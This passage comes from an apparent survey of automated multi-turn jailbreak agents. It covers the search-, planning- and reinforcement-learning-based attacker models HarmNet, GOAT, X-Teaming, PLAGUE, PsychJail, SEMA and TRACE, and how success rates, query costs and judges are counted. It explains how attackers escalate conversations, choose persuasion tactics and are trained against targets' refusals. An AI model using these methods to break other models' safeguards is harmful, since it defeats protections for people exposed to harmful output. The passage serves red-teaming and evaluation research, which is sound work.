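Tree and network searches keep several possible conversations open and drop the weak ones. *A Framework for Adaptive Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Narula, Rafiei Asl and colleagues, 2025) describes HarmNet, which begins with a network of topics related to the harmful request. It expands each topic into sentences and associated entities, and then into short chains of queries that lead from a harmless opening towards the request. HarmNet then rehearses the chains. A judge grades the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a second measure compares the reply's embedding with the attacker's goal. If either score rises too little from one turn to the next, the attacker model rewrites that query. HarmNet discards chains whose total scores are too low, then runs the best remaining chain turn by turn, allowing one last light rewrite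 of each query.

HarmNet compares many routes before the real attack begins, then stays on the one it picked, so it branches but does not switch during the attack. The branches may differ in strategy or only in topic, and the procedure treats both cases alike. MUSE, as Li, He and colleagues describe it, is closer to a search over strategies, because the branches of its tree are different moves that extend, decompose or redirect the harmful query.

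HarmNet's pruning rule can remove the wrong chains. If a five-turn chain needs a total harmfulness score of at least 10, HarmNet discards one that scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, even though it ends in a complete success. It keeps one that scores 2 on every turn, which never succeeds. Gradual escalation looks more like the first chain, so the rule penalizes one of the best-known multi-turn strategies. The rehearsals also use the target's replies, so a fair count of HarmNet's queries includes them.

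An agent can also branch after a failure. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) runs a conversation to its turn limit and, if the attack has failed, returns to an earlier turn and continues with a new plan. The formal rule picks the turn with the most progress among those where the target was still sufficiently cooperative. In practice, a language model estimates progress and cooperation and chooses the turn, so the rule is more a goal for the model than a calculation the program performs.

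### Flat scores, noisy scores and exhausted libraries

All these procedures need scores that differ between attempts, but a target that refuses everything gives every attempt the same score. In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) examined runs of TAP and found that scores jumped from 1, a completely harmless response, to 10, a full jailbreak, in one step. If that is typical, the best-scoring failure is no better a starting point than any other failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore told their attacker model to make each new attempt as different as possible from the ones in its memory, and to search only briefly around each.

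When every reply is a refusal, JSB's engagement and score both stay close to zero, however the queries vary. Each thread then switches strategy after every reply and works through the library in an order unrelated to the target. When it reseeds, it picks the highest of several near-zero scores. Mastermind's tournaments choose among candidates with equal scores, so its search around the retrieved combinations becomes random. MemoAttack's separate estimate for progress helps only if some attempts make progress.

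JSB's probabilities don't solve this because they measure Jev's confidence that a reply complies, not how close the target came to complying. A plain refusal scores near zero even if a small change to the query would have worked. Jev does distinguish a refusal from an answer to a harmless reading of the request, which might be a useful hint, but the switching rule treats both as a failure to engage.

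An attacker whose early attempts all score low can still improve. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the Data Sentinel defence. At first the defence immediately refused the attacker's simple queries, so the scores were uniformly low, but the attacker improved sharply after a few rounds of training. Its improvement against other defences was smoother. However, it could keep learning over many attempts, which is not possible for an agent limited to ten queries.

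Noisy scores can also make a failed attack look successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels of attack results and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. A longer search gives a judge more chances to pass a failed reply. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success is about 18% over 10 queries and 84% over 90.

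The effect of a false success during the search depends on which judge gives the final score. Tan and colleagues use separate final judges, so a false success ends the search early and will often count as a failure. In *REPRO* (2026), one model steers the search, stops it and supplies the reported success rate, so its false successes count as successes. Other judges agreed with it on the attacks it had accepted, but *REPRO* acknowledges that this check cannot bound the rate of false successes.

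JSB is especially sensitive to noise because it compares each score with the highest one so far. If an approach averages about 0.45 but one reply happens to get 0.60, the next reply in that thread is compared with 0.60, and a typical score of 0.45 triggers a switch away from an approach that was working. Reseeding has the same problem on a larger scale, because the highest score across six threads is likely to be an overestimate. Mastermind has a similar bias, since its fitness is the highest of up to ten scores. A bandit algorithm averages over many results, which reduces the effect of a single lucky one.

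An agent can also run out of strategies. JSB has four real approaches, and once it has tried them all, it can only retry them from a better starting point, a limit that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Mastermind has far more combinations than it could ever try, but they all draw on the same library. If its population converges on one combination, crossover only produces copies of it, so any variation has to come from mutation.

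To test how much better selection helps a weak library, Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 most effective of their 70 jailbreaks. Random choice from the remaining ten succeeded about 20% of the time, while several bandit algorithms reached about 50%. Sending the requests with no jailbreak succeeded about 44% of the time on average for the same models, so with a weak library the algorithms mostly learned to avoid jailbreaks that lowered the success rate.

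Some systems keep adding strategies for this reason. *DARWIN* expanded its pool from 50 strategies to 200, partly by collecting them from public sources. MemoAttack can generate a new strategy when its search stalls, and it retires old ones that have stopped working. However, *DARWIN* tests new strategies on a small model before adding them to the pool, which excludes any that would work only on a more capable target.

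## Choosing the next strategy by planning or by training

An attacker model can also choose the strategy itself, without a separate rule or search algorithm. In some agents, it reads the conversation and reasons in words about what to try next. In others, training has made it more likely to write messages that work, and it may never write out a strategy.

### Planning one turn at a time

GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) is an early and simple planner. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave a general-purpose attacker model written descriptions of seven known jailbreak techniques and let it choose among them. At every turn, the model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy for the next message, and the message. Only the message goes to the target. The model can combine several techniques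 in one message, and adding an eighth would require only a written description.

Each GOAT conversation runs for up to five turns, and a judge scores it only after it ends, so any change of strategy depends on how the attacker model interprets the replies. Pavlova and colleagues ran ten conversations for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a set drawn partly from AdvBench and HarmBench. At least one of the ten succeeded for 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations are independent, so the attacker model can't use anything from one in the next.

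GALA, Chen and colleagues' agent, keeps more explicit notes. After each reply, it updates a structured record called a belief state. This record lists the stage of the conversation, the number of refusals, a progress estimate from 0 to 1, the information gathered and still missing, the tactics already tried, and whether the last reply was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. GALA then writes a plan for the next turn, which includes a tactic, the reason for choosing it and the message to send.

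The notes seem to matter less than what GALA learns between attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, GALA with its learning switched off succeeded on 80% of requests, the same rate as GOAT with the same starting list of tactics. Learning tactics from successes raised this to 83%, as did learning better wording from failures, and using both raised it to 87%. Out of 100 requests, however, each kind of learning added only three or four successes.

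An agent of this kind also depends heavily on how accurately its attacker model judges the target's responses. When Chen and colleagues replaced their 72-billion-parameter attacker model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GALA's success rate on the same target fell to 51%. The weaker model underestimated its progress and sometimes recorded partial compliance as a refusal. GALA also uses its own assessment to decide whether to retry. Even with unlimited retries, its success rate stopped at 91% because it had counted as successes some attempts that the final judge rejected.

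### Planning whole conversations

*X-Teaming* divides the work among four roles:

- The **planner** writes 50 plans for each request, in five sets of ten, with the earlier sets in view so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each plan has a persona, a context, an approach and a series of phases that lead from a neutral topic to the request.
- The **attacker** writes the message for the current phase, using the plan, the conversation and the scores so far.
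- The **verifier** scores every reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 ends the conversation as a success.
- The **optimiser** rewrites a message if its reply scored lower than the previous phase did.

The agent picks ten of the 50 plans at random and tries each in a new conversation of at most seven turns. If the score stays level or rises, the conversation moves on to the next phase. If the score falls, the optimiser rewrites the message up to four times, and each rewrite uses one of the seven turns. If no rewrite restores the score, the agent keeps the best attempt and moves on anyway. The planner revises a plan only when the conversation has gone through every phase without success and has turns left. The agent drops a plan when the seven turns run out.

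Suppose the first three phases of a four-phase plan score 1, 3 and 2. Because the score dropped, the optimiser rewrites the third message. The new reply scores 3, which is enough to move on. The fourth phase, on the fifth turn, scores 4. That completes the plan without reaching the 5 needed for success, so the planner adds phases for the two remaining turns. If neither reply scores 5, the agent switches to another plan.

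These rules leave less room for reasoning than the four roles suggest. An unchanged score counts as progress, so if the target refuses every message and scores 1 each time, the optimiser never runs and the attacker continues through the plan. *X-Teaming* adapts the wording and later phases of a plan, but its largest change of strategy, moving to another plan, involves no reasoning. The planner writes all the plans before the first message, the next one is chosen at random, and each conversation starts with an empty history, so the reasons one plan failed can't influence the choice of the next. Li and colleagues fill this gap with a version in which the attacker model uses the full history to choose each plan.

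Ablations give some idea of what each part contributes. Against a Llama 3 8B model with extra training to resist multi-turn attacks, ten plans without the optimiser succeeded on 70.7% of requests. Allowing one rewrite raised this to 92.7%, while using 40 plans and no optimiser raised it to 97.6%. The percentages fit a test set of 41 requests. If so, the last two results differ by only two requests. But the 30 extra plans can add up to 210 turns, while rewrites count toward each plan's existing limit of seven.

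Unlike *X-Teaming*, which keeps no memory from one request to the next, the planner in *PLAGUE* (2025) stores each successful strategy with the request it worked on. For a new request, it retrieves up to two strategies whose original requests have similar embeddings, and adds a random one if it finds fewer than two. AutoDAN-Turbo instead searches its library by the target's reply, a method that *PLAGUE* found rarely produced a match.

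PLAGUE uses the retrieved examples to guide a plan with several steps. It discards the last step, which is usually close to the original request, and uses the others to prepare the conversation. A scorer rates each reply out of ten against the question for that step. If the score is below 7, the agent deletes the exchange from the target's history, keeps it in the attacker's, and tries again. The agent then makes repeated attempts at the original request, and the replies are scored against that request. It deletes the exchange if the score is below 3 and ends the attack as a success if the score is above 8. Every call to the target counts towards the query budget, even if the agent later deletes the exchange.

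PLAGUE reached 81.4% on OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% on Claude Opus 4.1. The Claude result depended on the method used in the final phase. With GOAT, PLAGUE did worse than existing attacks, but with Crescendo it improved on the best of them by 40.2% in relative terms. Its developers chose Crescendo for Claude, so part of the adaptation came from them rather than from PLAGUE.

### Training the attacker model

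Planning leaves the attacker model's weights unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. In the usual reinforcement learning setup, the state is the harmful request and the conversation so far, the action is the next message, and the reward comes from a judge that scores the target's replies. The target does not change, and training needs only its text replies, so an attacker with black-box access can do it.

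Most of these systems use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the attacker model produces a group of conversations. If conversation *i* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes messages more likely if they come from conversations with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative, while limiting how much the model can change. If four conversations earn 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four earn 0.1, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that request. A target that refuses everything therefore hinders training as well as search.

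**PsychJail** (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter attacker to choose its strategy explicitly. Each of the attacker's actions has three parts: a written reading of the target's state, the name of a tactic from a list of 40 persuasion techniques, and a message. The target receives only the message. The design borrows from the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory that a technique loses force once people recognise it as persuasion. By analogy, PsychJail models the target as having a hidden state that records which tactics it has become guarded against. The attacker can't observe that state, so it estimates it from the target's replies before picking a tactic.

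The model first learned the three-part format from 5,686 sample conversations, which the researchers deliberately did not select for success. Reinforcement learning then taught it which tactics work. With *s*ₜ for the judge's score on turn *t*, between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is:

ρ = the largest value of *s*ₜ / *t* in the conversation

The reward is zero if any turn breaks the required format, and a separate term rewards correct formatting. Dividing by *t* favours early success. A complete success earns 1 on turn 1 but only 0.33 on turn 3, which is less than a half-successful reply earns on turn 1.

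PsychJail averaged 87.3% success across four open models and three sets of requests, about one percentage point more than TROJail, the best earlier trained attacker in the comparison. Depending on the target, it succeeded with its first message on 63% to 71% of requests, so most of its successes came before there was any reply to read. Those successes can't come from reading the target's state and adjusting to it, which is what PsychJail was designed to do. Removing the rule that every turn must include a well-formed reading lowered success by 5.3 points, but the rule checks only the reading's format, not whether it is right. The same classifier supplied the training reward and the final scores, so the attacker may have learned to exploit some of the classifier's mistakes.

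**SEMA** (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker model no list of strategies and no examples of earlier attacks. It first fine-tunes the attacker on plans the attacker wrote itself, so that it reliably produces complete ones, and then applies reinforcement learning. The attacker gets one general instruction, which is that the last message, read in context, should call for the same answer as the original request.

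SEMA writes all its messages before the target replies to any of them. This makes training easier, because the model explores only sequences of messages, not every combination of messages and replies. But it also means that SEMA can adapt to targets only during training, not during an attack. Even so, its success rate on AdvBench averaged 80.1% across three targets, with one attempt per request.

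### Learning when to stop

A fixed plan keeps going after it has succeeded. An attacker that reads replies usually relies on an in-loop judge to end the attack, but the judge adds a model call to each turn and can stop the attack before it has succeeded. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids both problems by training the attacker to read each reply and decide whether to continue or stop. If it continues, it also writes the next message. Conversations are limited to ten turns.

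Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach the attacker this decision. Within one or two updates, it made the same choice regardless of the target's reply, always stopping after the first message in some runs and never stopping in others. Feng and colleagues call this "decision collapse". Penalizing long conversations and rewarding correct decisions mostly failed to prevent it.

They give three reasons. The untrained model tended to get the decision backwards, stopping after refusals and continuing after the target had complied. Once training had made either stopping or continuing very unlikely, the model no longer produced it, so no reward could make it likely again. And GRPO judges a conversation only relative to others in its group, while the right decision depends on whether the target's last reply fulfilled the request.

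Their solution trains the two skills separately. The attacker first learns from sample conversations that mark the correct decision at each turn. After that, reinforcement learning improves the messages while ordinary supervised learning corrects the decisions. The label for each decision comes from the training judge: stop if the last reply scored at least 0.9, otherwise continue. The total loss is

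*L* = *L*(messages) + α × *L*(decisions)

where α sets how much the decisions count. As Feng and colleagues raised α from zero, the attacker's accuracy at recognising success rose from 0.597 to 0.921 on a balanced test where guessing would give 0.5.

SEMA-Auto needs no judge during an attack because it has learned to imitate one, presumably including some of its mistakes. The judge's strictness in training also affects the length of the attacks. The attacker settled on conversations of about one turn when the success threshold was 0.7 and about two and a half turns when it was 0.95, while the reward it reached barely changed. The number of turns an attacker uses therefore doesn't depend only on how strongly the target resists.

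### Which turn earned the success

GRPO normally gives every message in a five-turn conversation the same advantage. If the attack succeeds, training reinforces a pointless second message as strongly as the one that led to the success, and if the attack fails, training discourages the useful messages along with the rest. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

To measure how much turns differ in importance, He and colleagues took conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, deleted one earlier exchange at a time, and had the target answer the same final message again. The target no longer gave a harmful reply for 47.1% of the deleted turns. They call the other 52.9% redundant. In failed conversations, deleting a turn made the attack succeed only 5.9% of the time.

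Their training method, TRACE, uses the same test to divide the reward. The credit for an earlier turn is the amount by which the final reply's harmfulness score falls when that turn is missing:

*c*ₜ = score of the original final reply − score without turn *t*

TRACE standardises these credits within the conversation and converts them into shares that add up to 1. In a conversation of *T* turns, the weight of an earlier turn is then:

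*m*ₜ = (1 − λ) + λ × (*T* − 1) × shareₜ

The final turn always has a weight of 1. When λ is 0, all turns count equally, and a higher λ shifts more of the reward to the turns that mattered. Suppose a conversation has three earlier turns, and deleting them lowers the final score by 0.8, 0.1 and 0. With λ at 0.5, their weights are about 1.70, 0.67 and 0.63. Their average is still 1, so TRACE redistributes the reward without increasing it.

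Failed conversations need another rule, because there is no success to take away. TRACE blames a message more if it looks unusual for its position compared with successful attacks on the same target. A message can be too openly harmful for an early turn, too harmless for a late one, or too far from the request. Any message that triggers a refusal gets an extra penalty. These rules depend on the target, because attacks on one model often recovered from an early refusal, while attacks on another rarely did.

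The deletion test is useful but can misjudge which turns matter. A target's replies vary, so a harmful reply may disappear by chance when the target answers again. If two turns serve the same purpose, deleting either one changes nothing, and the test counts both as redundant even though the attack needs one of them. A turn can also look essential only because the final message refers back to it. The test also requires *T* − 1 extra replies from the target for each successful conversation of *T* turns. Despite these problems, TRACE achieved a relative improvement of about 25% over the strongest earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

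### Drift from the original request

An attack can avoid refusals and still fail because the conversation has moved to another subject. Feng and colleagues call this intent drift in their work on SEMA. In their example, an attacker seeks instructions for breaking into someone's computer but ends up in a harmless discussion of the ethics of hacking. Gradual escalation depends on harmless openings, so some distance from the request is useful, but the conversation has to return to the request.

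Reading the replies can make drift worse, because the target may steer an early answer towards something safe. If the attacker builds its next message on that answer, each turn can move further from the request. SEMA avoids this by ignoring the replies. SEMA-Auto does read the replies, but when Feng and colleagues prepared its sample conversations, they still had the model write its messages in advance, because the untrained model drifted when it responded turn by turn.

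The reward can discourage drift as well. SEMA's judge gives the final reply three scores between 0 and 1, and combines them like this:

*R* = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original request. A dangerous and detailed reply to the wrong question, with scores of 0.1 for alignment and 0.9 for the other two, gets only 0.09 overall. A less detailed reply to the right question, with 0.9 for alignment and 0.5 for the others, gets 0.45.

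TRACE checks the attacker's messages instead of the target's reply. In failed conversations, it penalises a message if its embedding is less similar to the request than those of three quarters of the messages at the same turn in successful attacks. The threshold varies by turn, so a harmless opening isn't penalised if successful attacks also open that way.

During preparation, *PLAGUE* compares each reply with the current step of its plan rather than with the final request, which keeps the conversation on plan. This helps only if the plan leads toward the final request, so the scorer gives relevance four of its ten points, and the final phase returns to the original request.

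### Readable plans or trained weights

The designs differ in where their strategies come from and in what they need during an attack:

| Agent | Source of strategies | Reads replies | Judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Fixed list of seven | Yes | None |
| GALA | List of six that grows | Yes | The attacker model's own assessment |
| X-Teaming | New plans for each request | Yes | Scores every reply |
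| PLAGUE | Plans based on past successes | Yes | Scores every reply |
| PsychJail | List of 40, with a trained choice | Yes | None needed |
| SEMA | Training | No | None |
| SEMA-Auto | Training | Yes | None |
| TRACE | Training | Yes | Ends the attack on success |

Planners are easier to learn from because they write down their strategy. A developer can read a successful plan, see which approach it used, and look for the same weakness elsewhere. But the attack may have worked for a different reason than the one the attacker model gave. SEMA leaves only a transcript, so a developer has to infer its strategy from the messages.

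PsychJail falls in between, because it names a tactic at every turn. Feng and colleagues had two other models check 2,000 turns, and in 85.7% of them both agreed that the message used the named tactic. Training raised this from 78.3%. It also narrowed the attacker's repertoire, which never included 13 of the 40 tactics. On each target, the tactics that produced the first success were only as varied as two to three and a half tactics used equally often. A defender who studied only these attacks would learn about a few weaknesses in detail but nothing about the tactics the attacker had stopped trying.

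*X-Teaming* can use 70 target queries on each request in its standard setting, plus calls to the attacker, verifier and optimiser. SEMA-Auto uses at most ten queries per attempt, and half of its successful attempts took two turns or fewer. However, it needed many conversations with a target during training, and a query budget that starts with the attack doesn't include them.

Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same final judges and one attempt per request. Their HarmBench results are more useful than their AdvBench results, because the trained attackers had practised on most or all of AdvBench. Across five HarmBench targets, SEMA-Auto averaged a success rate of 82.2%, TRACE 67.9%, SEMA 67.4%, *X-Teaming* 52.2% and GOAT 17.6%. SEMA beat both planners, *X-Teaming* and GOAT, without reading the target's replies, so a well-trained fixed plan can work better than reacting.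 Reacting seems to help most on unfamiliar targets. SEMA and SEMA-Auto, which does read replies, had both trained against Llama 3.1 8B but not DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SEMA's success rate was 29.6 points lower on DeepSeek-V4-Flash than on Llama, while SEMA-Auto's was 10.7 points lower. The two also differ in their training, so reading replies may not explain the whole difference.

However, attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did poorly against the best-protected models, as did the planners. Feng and colleagues therefore trained new versions directly against each of these models. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto then reached 38.4% against GPT-6 Astra, while no untrained method exceeded 6.3%. TRACE had the same access to the target for training but reached only 3.8%, so that access was not enough by itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *X-Teaming*, which was designed to try ten plans. A planner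 with a stronger attacker model might also do better, as GALA's results with two different models suggest.

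## How success and query cost are counted

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the budget and the judge as well as the attack, and changing the budget or the judge can shift it by tens of percentage points.

### What the rate measures

Suppose an agent attempts *n* harmful requests and may collect several replies for each. The usual definition is:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one reply that the judge accepts) / *n*

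Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because it measures the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked. If an agent sends 50 queries for each of 100 requests and gets exactly one accepted reply for 80 of the requests, its ASR is 80%, although only 1.6% of its queries succeeded.

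Two success rates can fit this definition but measure different things. In 2023, one group reported an 89% success rate for its method, Generation Exploitation, on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for the gradient search of Zou and colleagues. Generation Exploitation had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the gradient search had one. Even if each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical study that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other.

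### What to count as cost

Papers describe an agent's cost with at least six different counts:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Turns | Exchanges in one conversation that the target remembers |
| Target queries | Every reply the target generates, in any conversation |
| Retries | Rewritten queries sent in place of failed ones |
| Restarts | Returns to the first turn or another earlier point |
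| Attacker-model calls | Plans, queries and rewrites |
| Judge calls | Scores given during or after the attack |

The total number of target queries already includes those from retries and restarts. Suppose an agent tries three plans for one request, each with five turns and two retries. It makes 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 target queries. If it writes each plan and each query in a separate call, it also makes 3 + 21 = 24 attacker-model calls, and scoring every reply takes 21 judge calls. A paper could accurately describe this as a five-turn attack, as three attempts or as 21 queries.

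*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 single-turn attacks by the number of queries sent to the target model. Every black-box attack needs these queries, and anyone running the attack can count them. Providers also limit queries or suspend accounts that send too many suspicious ones. Total computation is an alternative, but outsiders can't measure it for a closed model. The query count includes refusals, blocked replies and any queries an agent uses to warm up, and a batch of ten replies counts as ten. Calls to the attacker model go in a separate column.

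Average query counts also depend on whether failed requests are included. If an agent with a budget of 100 queries succeeds on half the requests at the fourth query and fails on the rest, it averages four queries per success but 52 per request. He and colleagues report the average per request. PAIR's averages, given earlier, are per success and leave out the queries used on failed requests.

The best attack can depend on how many queries the attacker can send. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, against 43.5% for Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of the request and needs no attacker model. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The five-query comparison matters more to a provider that blocks suspicious accounts quickly.

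An attack can send fewer queries to the target but make more calls to its attacker model. The ReNeLLM attack generally did so compared with other attacks that use an attacker model, because it may rewrite a query several times before sending it. PAIR showed the opposite pattern. Neither count reflects text length, the price of the calls or the human work of writing an attack by hand.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

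If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty, even though the attack is no better at the fiftieth try than at the first.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average over many requests can hide differences between them. A 5% success rate on the first try might mean that every request has a 5% chance. It might also mean that the attack always works on one request in twenty and never on the others, in which case fifty tries per request still give 5%.

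Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme version of this on two Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature and related settings, which control how random a model's replies are. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

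Adaptive tries are not independent, because the agent writes each query after reading the earlier replies. If it learns something useful, its chance of success rises. If it keeps refining a hopeless approach, its tries tend to fail together, and ten may be worth little more than one. In a remembered conversation, the earlier exchanges also affect how the target replies. A formula that allows for all this uses *h*ₜ, the chance that try *t* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed:

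*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ)

The simple formula is the special case in which every *h*ₜ equals *p*.

A change in *h*ₜ over an attack doesn't by itself show whether the agent is learning, because the mix of remaining requests changes too. Suppose half the requests have a 20% chance of success on every try and the other half have none. The success rate among remaining requests is 10% on the first try and only about 2% on the eleventh, since the agent has already succeeded on most of the easier ones. An agent that was improving could show the same decline.

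A better check gives a non-adaptive baseline the same number of tries as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, a judge that applied StrongREJECT's criteria accepted at least one reply for half of the requests, or about 42% by an informal manual check. An attack that succeeds on half of these requests with 100 queries per request has therefore gained little from its strategy.

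Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate on the same model by sampling 50 replies to each of 160 unchanged requests at a high temperature. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same requests. But many of the requests are not clearly harmful. In one category of ten requests, only one was for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy, so some of the replies counted as successes were ordinary help.

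### What the judge accepts

A judge needs a definition of success as well as good judgement. StrongREJECT's grader gives each reply a specificity score *s* and a convincingness score *c*, both from 1 to 5, and sets *r* to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The combined score is:

*z* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if *z* was above 0.5. One point on one scale can decide whether a request counts as a success. A reply with scores of 4 and 3 gets 0.625 and passes, while one with two 3s gets exactly 0.5 and fails.

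They compared this judge with a trained classifier and with keyword matching, which accepts any reply that contains no phrase from a list of refusals. PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 was 88% by keywords, 60% by the classifier and 8% by StrongREJECT's criteria. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, the average success rate over three models was 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by StrongREJECT's criteria. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than StrongREJECT's criteria on a fiction-based attack, which succeeded 37.3% of the time by those criteria but never by the classifier.

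Using one judge for every attack doesn't make a comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on different replies. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For one reply per request, the expected result is:

Reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rate is 60% for the first target, where the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, and 46% for the second, where those rates are 0.76 and 0.16. The second target looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. Two equally successful attacks on one target can also end up with different reported rates for this reason.

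### Five attacks under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested both the budget and the judge on five multi-turn attacks, using 159 behaviours from HarmBench. Three are Crescendo, ActorBreaker and *X-Teaming*. The fourth, Chain of Attack, follows a prepared series of questions and measures whether the replies are getting closer in meaning to the request. The fifth, Foot-in-the-Door, builds on small acts of compliance.

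For the budget test, each attack first ran with settings based on its original paper and a limit of 50 interactions. Each exchange with the target counted as one interaction, including retries. *X-Teaming* could try ten plans and ActorBreaker five. In the limited setting, each attack had one plan, no restarts, up to three retries per turn and up to ten interactions. Both settings capped conversations at five turns, so calling an attack "five-turn" doesn't identify which setting it used.

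For the judge test, the researchers took the attacks with the larger budget and counted a success only if three judges all accepted it. One judge came from Chain of Attack and one from Foot-in-the-Door. The third was the five-point scale that the other attacks used. These are the success rates on GPT-5, in percent:

| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original settings, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
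|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

The smaller budget lowered the success rates of attacks that rely on retries. Chain of Attack, which can backtrack repeatedly, lost 35 points, and *X-Teaming* lost 25 when limited to one of its ten plans. Crescendo, which follows one gradual strategy, hardly changed, and its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. Fewer retries are unlikely to help an attack, so this difference of eight behaviours may be chance, and similar gaps between attacks deserve little weight.

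The limits were not exactly equal either. Chain of Attack also sends its questions to the target without the conversation history, to measure how much the history contributes. Foot-in-the-Door first tests its opening question on the target. Zhang and colleagues removed this step from their later tests of individual components because it bypassed their framework. Both attacks may therefore have used more target queries than the number of interactions counted.

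The three-judge rule had the largest effect on Foot-in-the-Door, whose success rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. Its own judge seems unusually lenient toward it. In the limited setting, Chain of Attack's judge, which is about as lenient on other attacks, gave Foot-in-the-Door less than half the success rate that its own judge did. But the drop may exaggerate the attack's weakness, because an attack stops when its own judge accepts a reply. A lenient judge can therefore end the attack before it produces a reply that stricter judges would also accept.

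With both controls in place, Crescendo rises from last place to second on GPT-5, behind *X-Teaming*, and Foot-in-the-Door drops from second place to last. On the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, Crescendo comes first and *X-Teaming* second. These rankings apply to an attacker with one plan and ten interactions. They don't measure how well a method chooses among several plans, which *X-Teaming* and ActorBreaker were built to allow, so a developer who expects patient attackers also needs results for the larger budget.

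### When the judge also steers the attack

If the in-loop judge also supplies the final score, the agent has used its whole budget to search for replies that this judge accepts, including ones it accepts by mistake. In *AMT-X* (2026), a jury of models grades success, and its scores also decide which techniques the attacker drops and when it moves to the next phase. The developers therefore treat their success rate as an upper bound on what an attacker who sees only the target's replies would achieve.

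A separate final judge helps because it can score one reply per request, so its errors don't accumulate over the search. If the target fulfils none of 100 requests, an in-loop judge that sees 50 replies to each and wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies will report about 40 successes, by the arithmetic of Nguyen and colleagues. A final judge that scored only those 40 accepted replies, with the same error rate but unrelated errors, would probably reject them all. This protection disappears if the final judge scores all 50 replies to each request and keeps the best result.

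However, a reply that misleads one judge often misleads another. If the final judge accepted 30% of the 40 false successes, 12 would remain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges and found that when three misjudged a reply, the fourth did considerably worse than usual. For some behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. This weakens the three-judge rule of Zhang and colleagues, whose judges had different instructions but all ran on GPT-4o. A final judge built on a different model should share fewer errors with the in-loop judge, but measuring how many remain requires human labels.

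With human labels, researchers can also correct a reported success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people also consider harmful. A reported 80% with a precision of 0.3 becomes 24%, while a reported 50% with a precision of 0.7 becomes 35%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false successes but does not restore real ones that the judge missed. The study also recommends collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes the result more reliable but uses more target queries.

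*REPRO* proposes a similar check for its own results. A judge not used in the loop would score a sample of them, people would label the same sample, and the paper would report the new figure beside the original.

### Checking scores against people

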